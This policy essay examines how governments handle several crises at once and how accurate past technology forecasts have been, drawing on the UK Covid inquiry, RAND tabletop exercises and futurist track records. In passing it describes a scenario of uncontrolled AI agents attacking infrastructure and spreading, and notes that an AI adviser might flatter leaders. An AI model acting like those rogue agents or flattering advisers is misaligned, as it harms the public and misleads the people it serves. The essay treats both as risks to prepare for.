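Britain's pandemic preparations show what can happen when a government has to plan for two emergencies at once. In 2016, officials simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and drew 22 lessons from it. From 2018, they also had to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal, under Operation Yellowhammer.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, from July 2024, found that officials across the UK had paused pandemic work to free up staff for no-deal Brexit planning. In January 2019, the central team for civil emergencies kept only a few essential activities going alongside the Brexit work. Northern Ireland paused updates to its plans for a surge in patients throughout 2019 and had not resumed them when Covid-19 arrived. Scotland's pandemic board did not meet for about seven months. According to Jim Reed's *Report could highlight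 the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, the Department of Health slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 pieces of pandemic work, including plans for care homes.

By June 2020, the UK had not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons. The Independent quotes the inquiry's lawyer, Hugo Keith, suggesting at the start of the hearings that no-deal planning had "crowded out" the necessary work. The inquiry itself concluded more cautiously that the programme was already two years late and would have missed its deadline even without Operation Yellowhammer. The government had prepared mainly for influenza, so finishing the programme would not have fixed everything. The inquiry also blamed bureaucracy and the loss of experienced staff.

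Some of the no-deal work was useful later. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, told the inquiry that this work had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, learned more about its supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines.

No-deal planning therefore probably delayed work that was already going badly, and some of that planning later helped. But such disruption was common. Since 2009, at least 32 emergencies had led the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the UK government, to put other work aside. The inquiry concluded that there are "real limits on the state's capacity" to cope with several complex emergencies at once.

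The no-deal exit also had a set date, unlike the next pandemic and many of the challenges from an intelligence explosion. Nobody can say in which month people will have lost too much influence to AI, for example, so work on that problem could easily lose staff to whatever has the next deadline.

### What officials did in simulated AI crises

RAND has simulated AI crises to study how leaders would respond. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, which began in 2025, 10 to 16 people usually play the US president's senior national security advisers for two hours. They hear about a crisis and recommend a response, then receive a second briefing in which the crisis has usually got worse. Note-takers record what the players disagree about and what they wish they had. When RAND published its first results in October 2025, its researcher Rich Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios.

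*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these runs. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world.

The players' responses depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If the attacker was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to discourage further moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down computer networks. Mobilising against China would have made that cooperation very hard to get. The players did find some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting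 critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

They also found that they had no fast way to identify the attacker, no list of which systems to shut down first, and no plan for shutting them down. They wanted backups for services such as finance and food supply, communications that an AI could not have compromised, and a private channel to Beijing.

In the game described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had already built AGI and asked for government support. Over six runs, the players struggled to judge whether such claims were true. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have bypassed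 the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar difficulties among senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the exercise scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and the officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had no assessment of which systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first.

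These exercises are better evidence of what governments lack than of how many crises they can handle at once. RAND's note-takers were looking for missing capabilities, so they were likely to find some. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency runs, only 17 were current or former government officials. Each scenario also covered only one crisis or a few closely connected ones. To measure how well groups handle several crises at once, RAND could give half of them a second, unrelated crisis and compare their decisions with the other groups' decisions.

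### Finding the challenges that make others worse

Researchers who study simultaneous global crises, sometimes called a polycrisis, look for common causes and knock-on effects. A race to build AI could lead companies to skip safety tests and governments to develop new weapons, so slowing it would help with both. A pandemic could lead a government to take emergency powers, which a leader might refuse to give up. If leaders have time for only a few problems, it makes sense to choose some that affect many others.

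A simple interaction table can help find them. The compiler lists the challenges down the side and across the top, then asks how much harder each challenge at the top would become if the one at the side went badly. In this example, 0 means hardly at all, 1 means somewhat and 2 means much harder. AI takeover appears only at the top, because people would have few decisions left to make after a takeover.

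| If this goes badly | Races | Persuasion and distrust | Cyberattacks | Seizure of power | Pathogens | AI takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races between countries or companies | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Persuasion and distrust | 1 | – | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cyberattacks | 1 | 0 | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Seizure of power | 1 | 2 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 2 |
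| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | |

The totals on the right show which challenges most worsen the others. Races rank highest, though they are easy to leave out of a ranking by urgency because most of their harm comes through other problems. Cyberattacks also look more important here than they do alone, because hackers might take control of automated forces or steal an AI model and remove its safeguards. The totals at the bottom show which challenges are most worsened by the others, and seizure of power has the highest total.

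The scores are rough judgements, but the order stays the same if every 2 becomes a 1, which lowers the totals on the right to 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2. A change from 0 to 1 could still separate persuasion from cyberattacks, so it would be sensible for several people to fill in the table independently and discuss the cells where they disagree. The totals also leave out how bad each challenge is. Engineered pathogens score lowest, but a single release could kill most people on Earth, so the table should only be used to adjust a ranking based on urgency and stakes.

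### Remedies that clash

A second table can list remedies down the side, because solving one problem may worsen another. Surveillance is the clearest example. A system that helps a government catch people building biological weapons could also help it find its political opponents. A compiler who looked only at pathogens would therefore recommend a system that someone looking only at seizures of power would reject.

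Sometimes a narrower remedy avoids most of the conflict. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten RAND exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Much of this can be done by testing sewage, air and hospital samples for new diseases, which would be of little use to a dictator. Unlike monitoring suspects, it would also detect natural outbreaks and accidents. But it detects a pathogen only after its release, so it can't fully replace police work.

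Other conflicts are harder to avoid. Sharing the most capable AI systems among several independent groups makes it harder for one group to seize power, but gives more people access to systems that could help them design weapons. Predd and colleagues found that some ways of speeding up American AI development could make a crisis with China more dangerous. The Viral Uplift players also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. Leaders can't delegate such choices to a ministry responsible for only one side, because a health ministry and a security service would each put its own problem first.

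### Whether governments could handle more

The limits on leaders' attention might matter less than this suggests, because most government work never reaches them. Ministries can regulate DNA suppliers, repair software and help young workers at the same time. Businesses and charities can also do some of the work. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) recommends this on the grounds that governments alone are unlikely to manage AI's risks in time. This is a strong objection to judging a whole society's capacity by its cabinet's. But parallel work depends on having separate staff. In Britain, planning for a pandemic and planning for a no-deal Brexit drew on some of the same people, even though the objectives were different.

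A crisis can also make governments act much faster. Jones and Baumgartner's budget data contain sudden, very large changes as well as long periods of neglect. The officials in the European exercises saw that a crisis could bring the attention, money and political will to build something lasting. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, told the Covid inquiry that more radical thinking had been possible only during emergencies, when the whole system was working together. By then it was too late to prepare. It is also risky for leaders to speed things up by bypassing normal procedures, since some of those procedures exist to stop anyone from taking too much power.

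AI advisers could help leaders make more decisions by summarising evidence, drafting options and predicting their effects in minutes, even if people still had to consider the advice at their usual speed. But more advice can also make matters worse. Washington Monthly's *Low Information Lawmakers* (2015) quotes Baumgartner and Jones: "The more information, the greater the problem of setting priorities".

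An AI adviser could reduce how much a leader has to read, but somebody must then decide what it leaves out. Robert Kennedy warned that vital facts can be lost as information passes through many people on its way to the president. He also often saw advisers change their opinions to suit what they thought the president wanted to hear, and an AI system trained to please its users might do the same. To counter these problems, Kennedy recommended having advisers argue with one another in front of the president. Several independently built AI systems could do this too, but the president would need time to listen to them. Leaders who distrusted AI would also still want people to check its advice.

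AI would probably save leaders the most time by helping ministries settle more issues without them. For the cabinet in the example, which can settle nine decisions a year, to keep up with 60, ministries would have to settle the other 51. If they let AI make those decisions, they could cause the gradual loss of human influence that is also on the list.

### Dividing up the list

A useful list should record both how urgent each challenge is and how much of a leader's time it needs, because the two can differ. Engineered pathogens are among the most urgent challenges, but a health ministry with enough money can buy protective equipment without involving the president every week. An agreement with a rival country to slow an AI race needs the president's authority, and so does a choice between conflicting remedies. Leaders with time for three items could reasonably start with AI races, outside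 testing of the most capable AI systems, and control of military AI.

Control of military AI needs attention from other institutions too, because the leader may be the one whose power needs limiting. Legislatures and courts also have limited attention, and a crisis that occupies the president will often occupy them as well. A standing committee on military AI could keep working while the rest of the legislature dealt with something else.

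Someone still needs to watch the challenges that can wait and notice when they become urgent. The European officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance, so they would not have to argue about what counted as a crisis while it was happening. For job losses, the threshold might be a certain rise in youth unemployment. For space, it might be the first factory in orbit that makes most of its own parts.

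Several of the UK Covid inquiry's recommendations would suit this kind of list. The inquiry recommended a single cabinet-level committee to oversee preparations for major emergencies, risk assessments that examine how different risks combine, and an independent body to check whether the country is ready. The UK government has since reported significant changes to its crisis structures. Whether they work will depend partly on whether preparations continue when the next urgent problem needs staff. A government could require any department that pauses preparations to deal with another emergency to tell the legislature and set a date for resuming them.

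## How well earlier attempts foresaw the effects of new technologies

Before a government spends money on a list of future problems, it needs some idea of how often such lists have been right. Past forecasts can help, as long as whoever scores them separates predictions of a technology from predictions of its effects. Someone in 1900 might have foreseen that millions of people would own cars without realising that cars would create suburbs. Timing also matters, because a person might have foreseen the suburbs too late for anyone to plan the roads.

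*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

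### The American list of 1937

The closest historical equivalent to today's lists is *Technological Trends and National Policy*, which the US National Resources Committee published in July 1937. The sociologist William Ogburn directed the report, which was 450,000 words long according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) lists the 13 inventions that the committee said might soon have large social effects. The table sorts them by a rough judgement of how much they have mattered in the United States since.

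| Later importance | Inventions |
|---|---|
| Very important | Mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, photoelectric cell, synthetic rubber, television |
| Important for some uses or for a time | Fibres made from cellulose, facsimile transmission, trailers, helicopters and similar aircraft |
| Minor | Prefabricated houses, gasoline made from coal, crops grown in tanks of nutrients |

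Six of the 13 were clear successes. The success rate is 46% if the four partial successes count as wrong, and 67% if they are excluded.

The committee also foresaw some social effects. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper article about the report, quotes Ogburn asking whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus workers to northern and western cities, and whether governments would act in time. He thought the effect on Black people might be catastrophic. By the late 1960s, machines picked nearly all American cotton and millions of Black Southerners had moved to those cities, though factory jobs and segregation also gave them reasons to leave. The committee expected television to make propaganda more powerful. Its prediction that air conditioning "may or may not" affect southern cities within a generation was less helpful, because it could not have been wrong. Air conditioning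 did help those cities grow.

Timing was harder to predict. *Machines Pick Cotton, But*, a November 1938 article in Scientific American, predicted in its headline that adoption would be very slow and would bring no "economic revolution". The prediction held for the next ten years but not for the next thirty.

Ten years after the report, the world had atomic bombs, mass-produced penicillin, jet aircraft, radar and electronic computers. None of these is on the list of 13 inventions, though the full report covers much more. If these five were the only major omissions, the list missed five of the 11 most important technologies of its time, or 45%.

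The omissions had different causes. Nobody could have listed the atomic bomb, because scientists had not yet discovered nuclear fission. According to a National Academies history, *Nature* published a report on fission in February 1939, and President Roosevelt received a warning about its military use that October. Governments were keeping radar secret. Few people had taken much interest in penicillin since Alexander Fleming described it in 1929, but a more thorough search might have found it.

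In 1937, Ogburn's team could look at machines that already worked and consider what they would do decades later. People may lose this advantage in an intelligence explosion. The committee studied 19 highly useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use, another 14 before commercial success, and 12 more before the invention became important. If AI made only the first stage ten times as fast, the total would fall from 50 years to about 28. If it made every stage ten times as fast, only five years would pass between a working model and its main effects.

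Even 30 years' notice led to little preparation. The committee wanted a permanent board to watch for new inventions and coordinate planning. Congress abolished the committee's successor in 1943, before the cotton picker came into wide use.

### What people expected of the telephone

For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues collected predictions about the telephone from between 1876 and about 1940, compared them with what happened, and looked at how the forecasters had reached them. The best forecasters tended to combine technical knowledge with a sense of what customers would pay for. In 1878, when telephone exchanges had just begun, Alexander Graham Bell told investors that wires could connect homes, shops and factories through a central office. But Bell was unusually well placed to make his prediction come true, so his success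 is limited evidence that an outsider could have foreseen the same thing.

The telephone often had opposite effects at once. It made skyscrapers practical, because messengers would otherwise have filled the lifts, but it also let companies move their factories away from their offices and helped people live further from the centre. Someone who predicted only that cities would become more crowded would have been half right. AI could likewise have opposite effects on the balance between attack and defence, which is a reason to describe how a technology might change something before predicting the direction of the change.

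Verdicts on old forecasts can also change. A post on ibiblio points out that the telephone is still developing because of mobile phones. A prediction that nearly everyone would carry a telephone in their pocket would have looked wrong when Pool's book came out, but it looks right now.

In 1968, Pool contributed to a book of essays about the year 2018. The historian Jill Lepore, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), found that most of the machines the contributors expected had been invented, but that most of these had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated". One contributor, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly predicted that sending pictures and text would become almost as common as telephoning, but said he could not guess what all this would do to the world.

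### Whether the scores are encouraging

The most detailed scores come from a study of three famous science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains that he chose them because they were known for entertaining readers, and he wanted to avoid selecting people who were famous for being right. Even so, writers whose futures soon looked silly may have been less likely to stay famous. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. The table covers those that looked at least 30 years ahead, excluding 69 that Arb judged ambiguous or near misses.

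| Author | Technology alone | Economic and cultural effects | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 129 of 277 (47%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Together | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 171 of 389 (44%) |

All three, like the forecasters Wise studied, predicted new technologies more accurately than their effects. Asimov predicted in 1964 that people would read documents on their telephone screens by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

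Karnofsky finds the record of earlier predictions mediocre but far from hopeless. On the predictions that Arb rated most difficult, Asimov and Clarke were right 24 times out of 45, while Heinlein was right only once in 17. Karnofsky argues that these were casual guesses, and that today's researchers should do better because they survey experts, state probabilities and spend thousands of hours on AI forecasts.

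The software engineer Dan Luu is much less impressed. When he scored well-known futurists himself, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. He objects that Karnofsky leaves out near misses, which Luu would count as wrong. Counting all 69 ambiguous predictions and near misses as wrong would lower the three writers' combined score from 44% to 37%. Luu also objects that Arb gave full marks to some statements too vague to be wrong, such as one that computers "may well" foster creativity. Karnofsky hopes that modern methods will do better, but Luu replies that adding probabilities to a forecast doesn't help if a guess about one crucial number determines the result.

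Part of this dispute is about how to score forecasts. Kurzweil's supporters say he has been right 86% of the time. Arb first counted Heinlein's forecast of a single electronic "brain" controlling all aircraft as correct, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score some of Asimov's predictions on the same scale, and its scores matched Arb's on seven out of ten. Luu accepts that the three writers did better than the futurists he reviewed, even under stricter scoring.

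Whether the difference between 37% and 7% matters depends on how much preparation costs. Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent $10 billion of damage if a predicted problem arrived. At a 37% chance, it would prevent $3.7 billion of damage on average, well above its cost. At 7%, it would prevent $0.7 billion, which is less than its cost. Cheap precautions against very large dangers make sense under either score, but expensive ones need better evidence than a forecaster's general record.

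Forecasts about computers have often been more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technology predictions for the year 2000, which a panel later judged for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002). The panel found fewer than half good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct. No other field scored above 50%. This is probably because computing kept getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate, so forecasters could extend the trend.

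But a trend can stop, and people can misjudge its effects even if it continues. Kurzweil expected gains in life expectancy to accelerate, reaching more than a year every year by 2011. Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. Forecasters can rely on steady trends in computing to predict AI's capabilities, but can rely on them less to predict what those capabilities will do to politics or family life.

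Wise found that the accuracy of predictions was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the subject of the prediction. Luu thinks deep knowledge helps, citing Microsoft's accurate internal memos about the internet in the 1990s, but he chose his successful examples from memory. He also mentions that Steve Ballmer had similar access to information but said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

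Experts can also be too cautious. F. H. Clauser, quoted in *Conservatives*, wrote in 1967 that engineers consistently underestimated progress in aircraft and radar because the immediate problems looked formidable. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, mocked people who predicted atomic power. The first chain reaction came five years after his death, as Clarke points out in an essay reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017).

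### Accurate warnings that changed little

Once scientists knew that a chain reaction was possible, some of them foresaw its political effects well. In November 1944, a committee led by the metallurgist Zay Jeffries at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory described peaceful uses of nuclear energy, including power and research, warned of surprise nuclear attacks, and called for an international authority to control the technology. In June 1945, a second Chicago committee, led by the physicist James Franck, warned that the United States could not keep its knowledge secret for long and that using the bomb without warning would start an arms race. It recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first, and estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead.

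The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima. The Franck committee was less accurate about what would follow. It feared that a country with fewer bombs might be tempted to launch a surprise attack, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

These warnings had little effect, and more accurate predictions would not have removed the obstacles they faced. The Franck Report reached Washington less than two months before Hiroshima, after the government's main advisory committee on the bomb had recommended using it without warning. A panel of leading physicists then advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Secrecy kept the public and most of Congress out of the discussion. International control also needed Soviet agreement, and postwar talks at the United Nations failed.

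Biologists had more success in 1975, partly because they controlled the work they were worried about. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Researchers had already paused some experiments. Those at the meeting agreed on precautions, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and set stricter ones for experiments with a higher estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on similar principles the following year.

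The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This probably made it easier to reach agreement in less than four days, but both problems remained. The Soviet Union was already building a huge, secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Similarly, an AI company can agree on tests for its own models much more easily than on who may use them in a war.

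Early warnings about computers and privacy led to laws, but these mostly addressed the danger people had foreseen. In the mid-1960s, American officials considered a national data centre that would combine federal records. Critics told Congress that it could end up holding a file on every citizen, and the government dropped the plan. The Privacy Act of 1974 gave people rights to see and correct many records that federal agencies held about them. Critics also worried about credit agencies, but few foresaw that people would give companies their searches, photographs and locations in return for free services. Pool came closer than most when he predicted in his 1968 essay that a researcher at a computer console would be able to combine people's school, shopping and social security records. He also asked whether this would be legal.

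The biologists could change their own experiments, and Congress could regulate federal agencies, but the Chicago scientists could not direct the American or Soviet government. Anyone who lists a challenge should therefore also name who could act on the warning and check that they will receive it in time.

### Reading old forecasts fairly

Some forecasters look more accurate in hindsight than they were. Luu describes how futurists make hundreds of predictions and later mention only the successful ones, so readers may hear about twenty correct predictions but not the other 480. The best protection is to collect all of a person's predictions before checking any of them, and to decide in advance what would count as wrong. Hindsight may bias even Arb's difficulty ratings, because a prediction that came true can seem more obvious than it was.

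A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a successful forecast does not have to be accurate. The argument is sensible, but it could excuse almost any failed prediction of disaster. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not happen, partly because farmers adopted more productive crops. But Ehrlich had written that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs", so he cannot say his warning prevented it.

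Asilomar allows a better check, because the National Institutes of Health began relaxing the rules within a few years. No known epidemic has come from the kind of experiment discussed there. Under the original rules, that could have meant either that the precautions worked or that the danger was small. None followed when the rules were relaxed, which suggests that the scientists had overestimated the danger of most experiments, though they had good reason to be careful when they knew less. Someone compiling a list of challenges today could prepare for this kind of check by writing down what should happen if nobody acts, and what should change if people do.

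### How much of a list to expect to be wrong

Broad headings, such as new weapons or new ways to gain power, will usually turn out to be right, but this is little evidence of foresight because almost any century brings both. The specific claims under them are much more likely to be wrong. The historical scores suggest that about half of the predicted technologies, and perhaps two thirds of the predicted social effects, will be wrong or badly timed. These figures are only a starting point, because today's lists have more research behind them than most of the scored predictions had, but an intelligence explosion would be much further from anything people have experienced.

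The cotton picker's effects were easier to foresee than most because they followed directly from its purpose. It replaced workers, many of whom had to find jobs elsewhere. Forecasters have done worse when the outcome depended on what people chose to do with a technology. On that basis, claims that AI will find software flaws or replace particular workers deserve more confidence than claims about whether voters will trust AI advice or whether wealth from AI will make societies more careful.

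Omissions are harder to estimate. By a rough count, the 1937 committee left out nearly half of the major technologies of the next ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a decade to bring a century's worth of change, so the missing share could easily be larger. Their summary of the last century names 28 technologies, from penicillin to deep learning, and only farm machinery overlaps with the 1937 list. Most of the 28 were too far off for Ogburn's committee to foresee. But MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out television, plastics and air conditioning, which were on the 1937 list, so two careful groups can disagree about which technologies mattered most, even with hindsight.

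A forecast can also include the right development but give it too little weight. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, the retired federal analyst Paul Crabtree judged about 80% of H. G. Wells's predictions from 1901 to be at least partly right, an unusually good score. Wells recognised that aeroplanes had a future but mentioned them only in a footnote.

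## Testing whether the list is speculation

Sceptics make four objections to lists of this kind. AI may change society too slowly for the problems to arise at the same time. The lists may treat remote possibilities as if they were certain. They may serve the AI industry and distract people from the harm it already does. And a danger that depends on a long chain of uncertain steps may be too unlikely to plan for. A reader can accept one of these objections and reject the others, so each has to be judged on its own evidence.

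### Whether society could change that fast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think of AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates invention (new AI methods), application (products that use those methods) and adoption (people and organisations changing how they work). They argue that nearly all of AI's benefits and harms come from its use, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden change in society.

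Slides from a talk by Narayanan divide adoption into two stages, with an example of each and a way to measure it. The table adds the main limits from the essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding into popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Application | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and knowledge that nobody has written down | Studies of how much it helps professionals |
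| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Habits and learning | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each person | Organisations, laws and the need for collective action | Economic indicators |

More research does not always produce more new ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. An analysis of over a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Applications can be even slower. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but took more than twenty years because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

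Adoption took longest with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric power raised productivity little, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. Narayanan's slides suggest that AI may follow a similar path. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

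The most important part of the argument is that many of these limits lie outside the AI system. A model that redesigns itself still can't make a hospital change its procedures or shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. If the argument is right, governments could deal with most of the challenges one at a time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think institutions change slowly, but they expect this to leave society unprepared when AI's effects arrive, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to delay those effects. Who is right probably depends on the challenge. A hospital can refuse to use an AI system, but a hacker doesn't need anyone's permission, and an AI company can start using its own models the day they are ready. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also excludes military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. Their argument therefore largely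 leaves out coups, drone armies and a race between armed forces, which are among the challenges where speed matters most.

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if the field got there. In their November 2026 update, Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But they now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests to give early warning of it.

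The update also criticises people who take only one side of the problem seriously. Many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's harshest critics, assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and resist even self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform so that they can keep doing their job. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend something similar, although the two groups disagree about speed.

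### How an "if" becomes a duty

In *If and Then* (2007), a paper about the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a pattern of reasoning. Someone supposes that a technology might be possible, describes what would follow, and ends up treating the technology as something on its way that demands attention now, although nothing in the argument has shown it to be more likely. Nordmann also argued that people have a limited amount of ethical concern, and that directing it at incredible futures takes it away from developments already under way.

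The entry on other stars can easily fall into this pattern. If AI does most research, industry might expand into space. If it does, someone might build probes that can copy themselves. The first settlers could then hold their star systems indefinitely, so countries should agree on rules before anyone launches. That recommendation depends on a machine that nobody has built and on a guess about how easily settlers could defend a star system, even though it sounds like an ordinary diplomatic task. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly state these claims as conditional, but they include a legal framework for claims on resources beyond Earth among the things people can work on today.

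Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that people should direct their concern wherever it can protect or create the most value, rather than worry about speculation. A rule against discussing speculative cases would leave scientists without ethical guidance on what they might develop next, and would rule out some of the most important ethical work. Planning for a pandemic also means thinking about something that may not happen for decades.

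Armin Grunwald, who studies how societies assess new technology, took a position between the two in *From Speculative Nanoethics to Explorative Philosophy of Nanotechnology* (2010). He accepted that far-fetched scenarios are a poor basis for decisions, but thought exploring them can clarify concepts and show what people are assuming. He argued that people should examine how much of a scenario is knowledge and how much is guesswork before using it to guide action.

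Nordmann has been right about the most ambitious forms of nanotechnology, which are still largely theoretical almost twenty years later. But worrying about how chatbots talk to teenagers would also have seemed strange in 2007, and New York now has a law on it. Grunwald's distinction is the most useful of the three for someone compiling a list, because an entry can be worth a few researchers' time without being worth a treaty. It is harder to apply to challenges whose windows of opportunity close early, since by the time one looks likely it may be too late to act. Whether to act on these depends on how great a burden it would be to do so before anyone is sure.

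### Whose interests the lists serve

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the warnings "politics masked as predictions". He points out that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the ones building it. He argues that the warnings make them look like humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and control by a few people. Amazon warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates get much less attention. He cites as an example the 2023 US executive order on AI, which mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models.

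In her post *AI will not "launch" again*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) argues that "AI" is a bad name for the problems the world faces. She wrote in September that the real risks of the following six months were elections in the United States and Europe, wars, damage to the environment, and inequality so extreme that governments struggle to regulate companies. In her view these are problems of governance, and solving them will require redistribution that still gives people reasons to work and build communities. She also accuses the tech industry of getting Britain to pay £100 million a year for industry lobbyists in its AI Security Institute, but she cites no source.

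A warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to profit, as when a drug company warns about a disease. O'Sullivan's argument is a better reason to check a list's recommendations than to reject its predictions. Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's recommendations would limit the largest companies. For example, they recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Other recommendations would benefit those companies, especially removing bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI in government. Someone compiling a list could note who would profit from each recommendation. Bryson's concern about companies that governments can't control overlaps with the entry on concentrated power, although she would not wait for an intelligence explosion to act on it.

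Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that warnings like these distract people from present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, with the methods of analysis fixed in advance. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about the present harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi concluded that public debate should not be "either-or", according to the University of Zurich, where he works.

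This is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one kind of risk. It is weaker evidence about governments, O'Sullivan's main concern, because an official who spends the week on one problem can't spend it on another. Britain had this problem when it planned for a no-deal Brexit and a pandemic at the same time. A proper test would compare how regulators divided their staff and budgets before and after superintelligence became a political issue.

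Ignoring the subject also has a downside. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that the political left has chosen to mock or ignore AI, and so has left the debate to the right. If so, people who care most about workers and inequality may have little say in the decisions that affect them.

### What five uncertain steps add up to

Suppose a seizure of power using AI requires five things: AI as good as the best human experts, capable robots, one person in control of both, safeguards that fail, and an attempt that succeeds. If each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is:

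$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

A sequence of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If each of ten steps has a 70% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 3%. A detailed story can therefore seem more believable than it should, because readers judge each event separately and don't multiply the probabilities.

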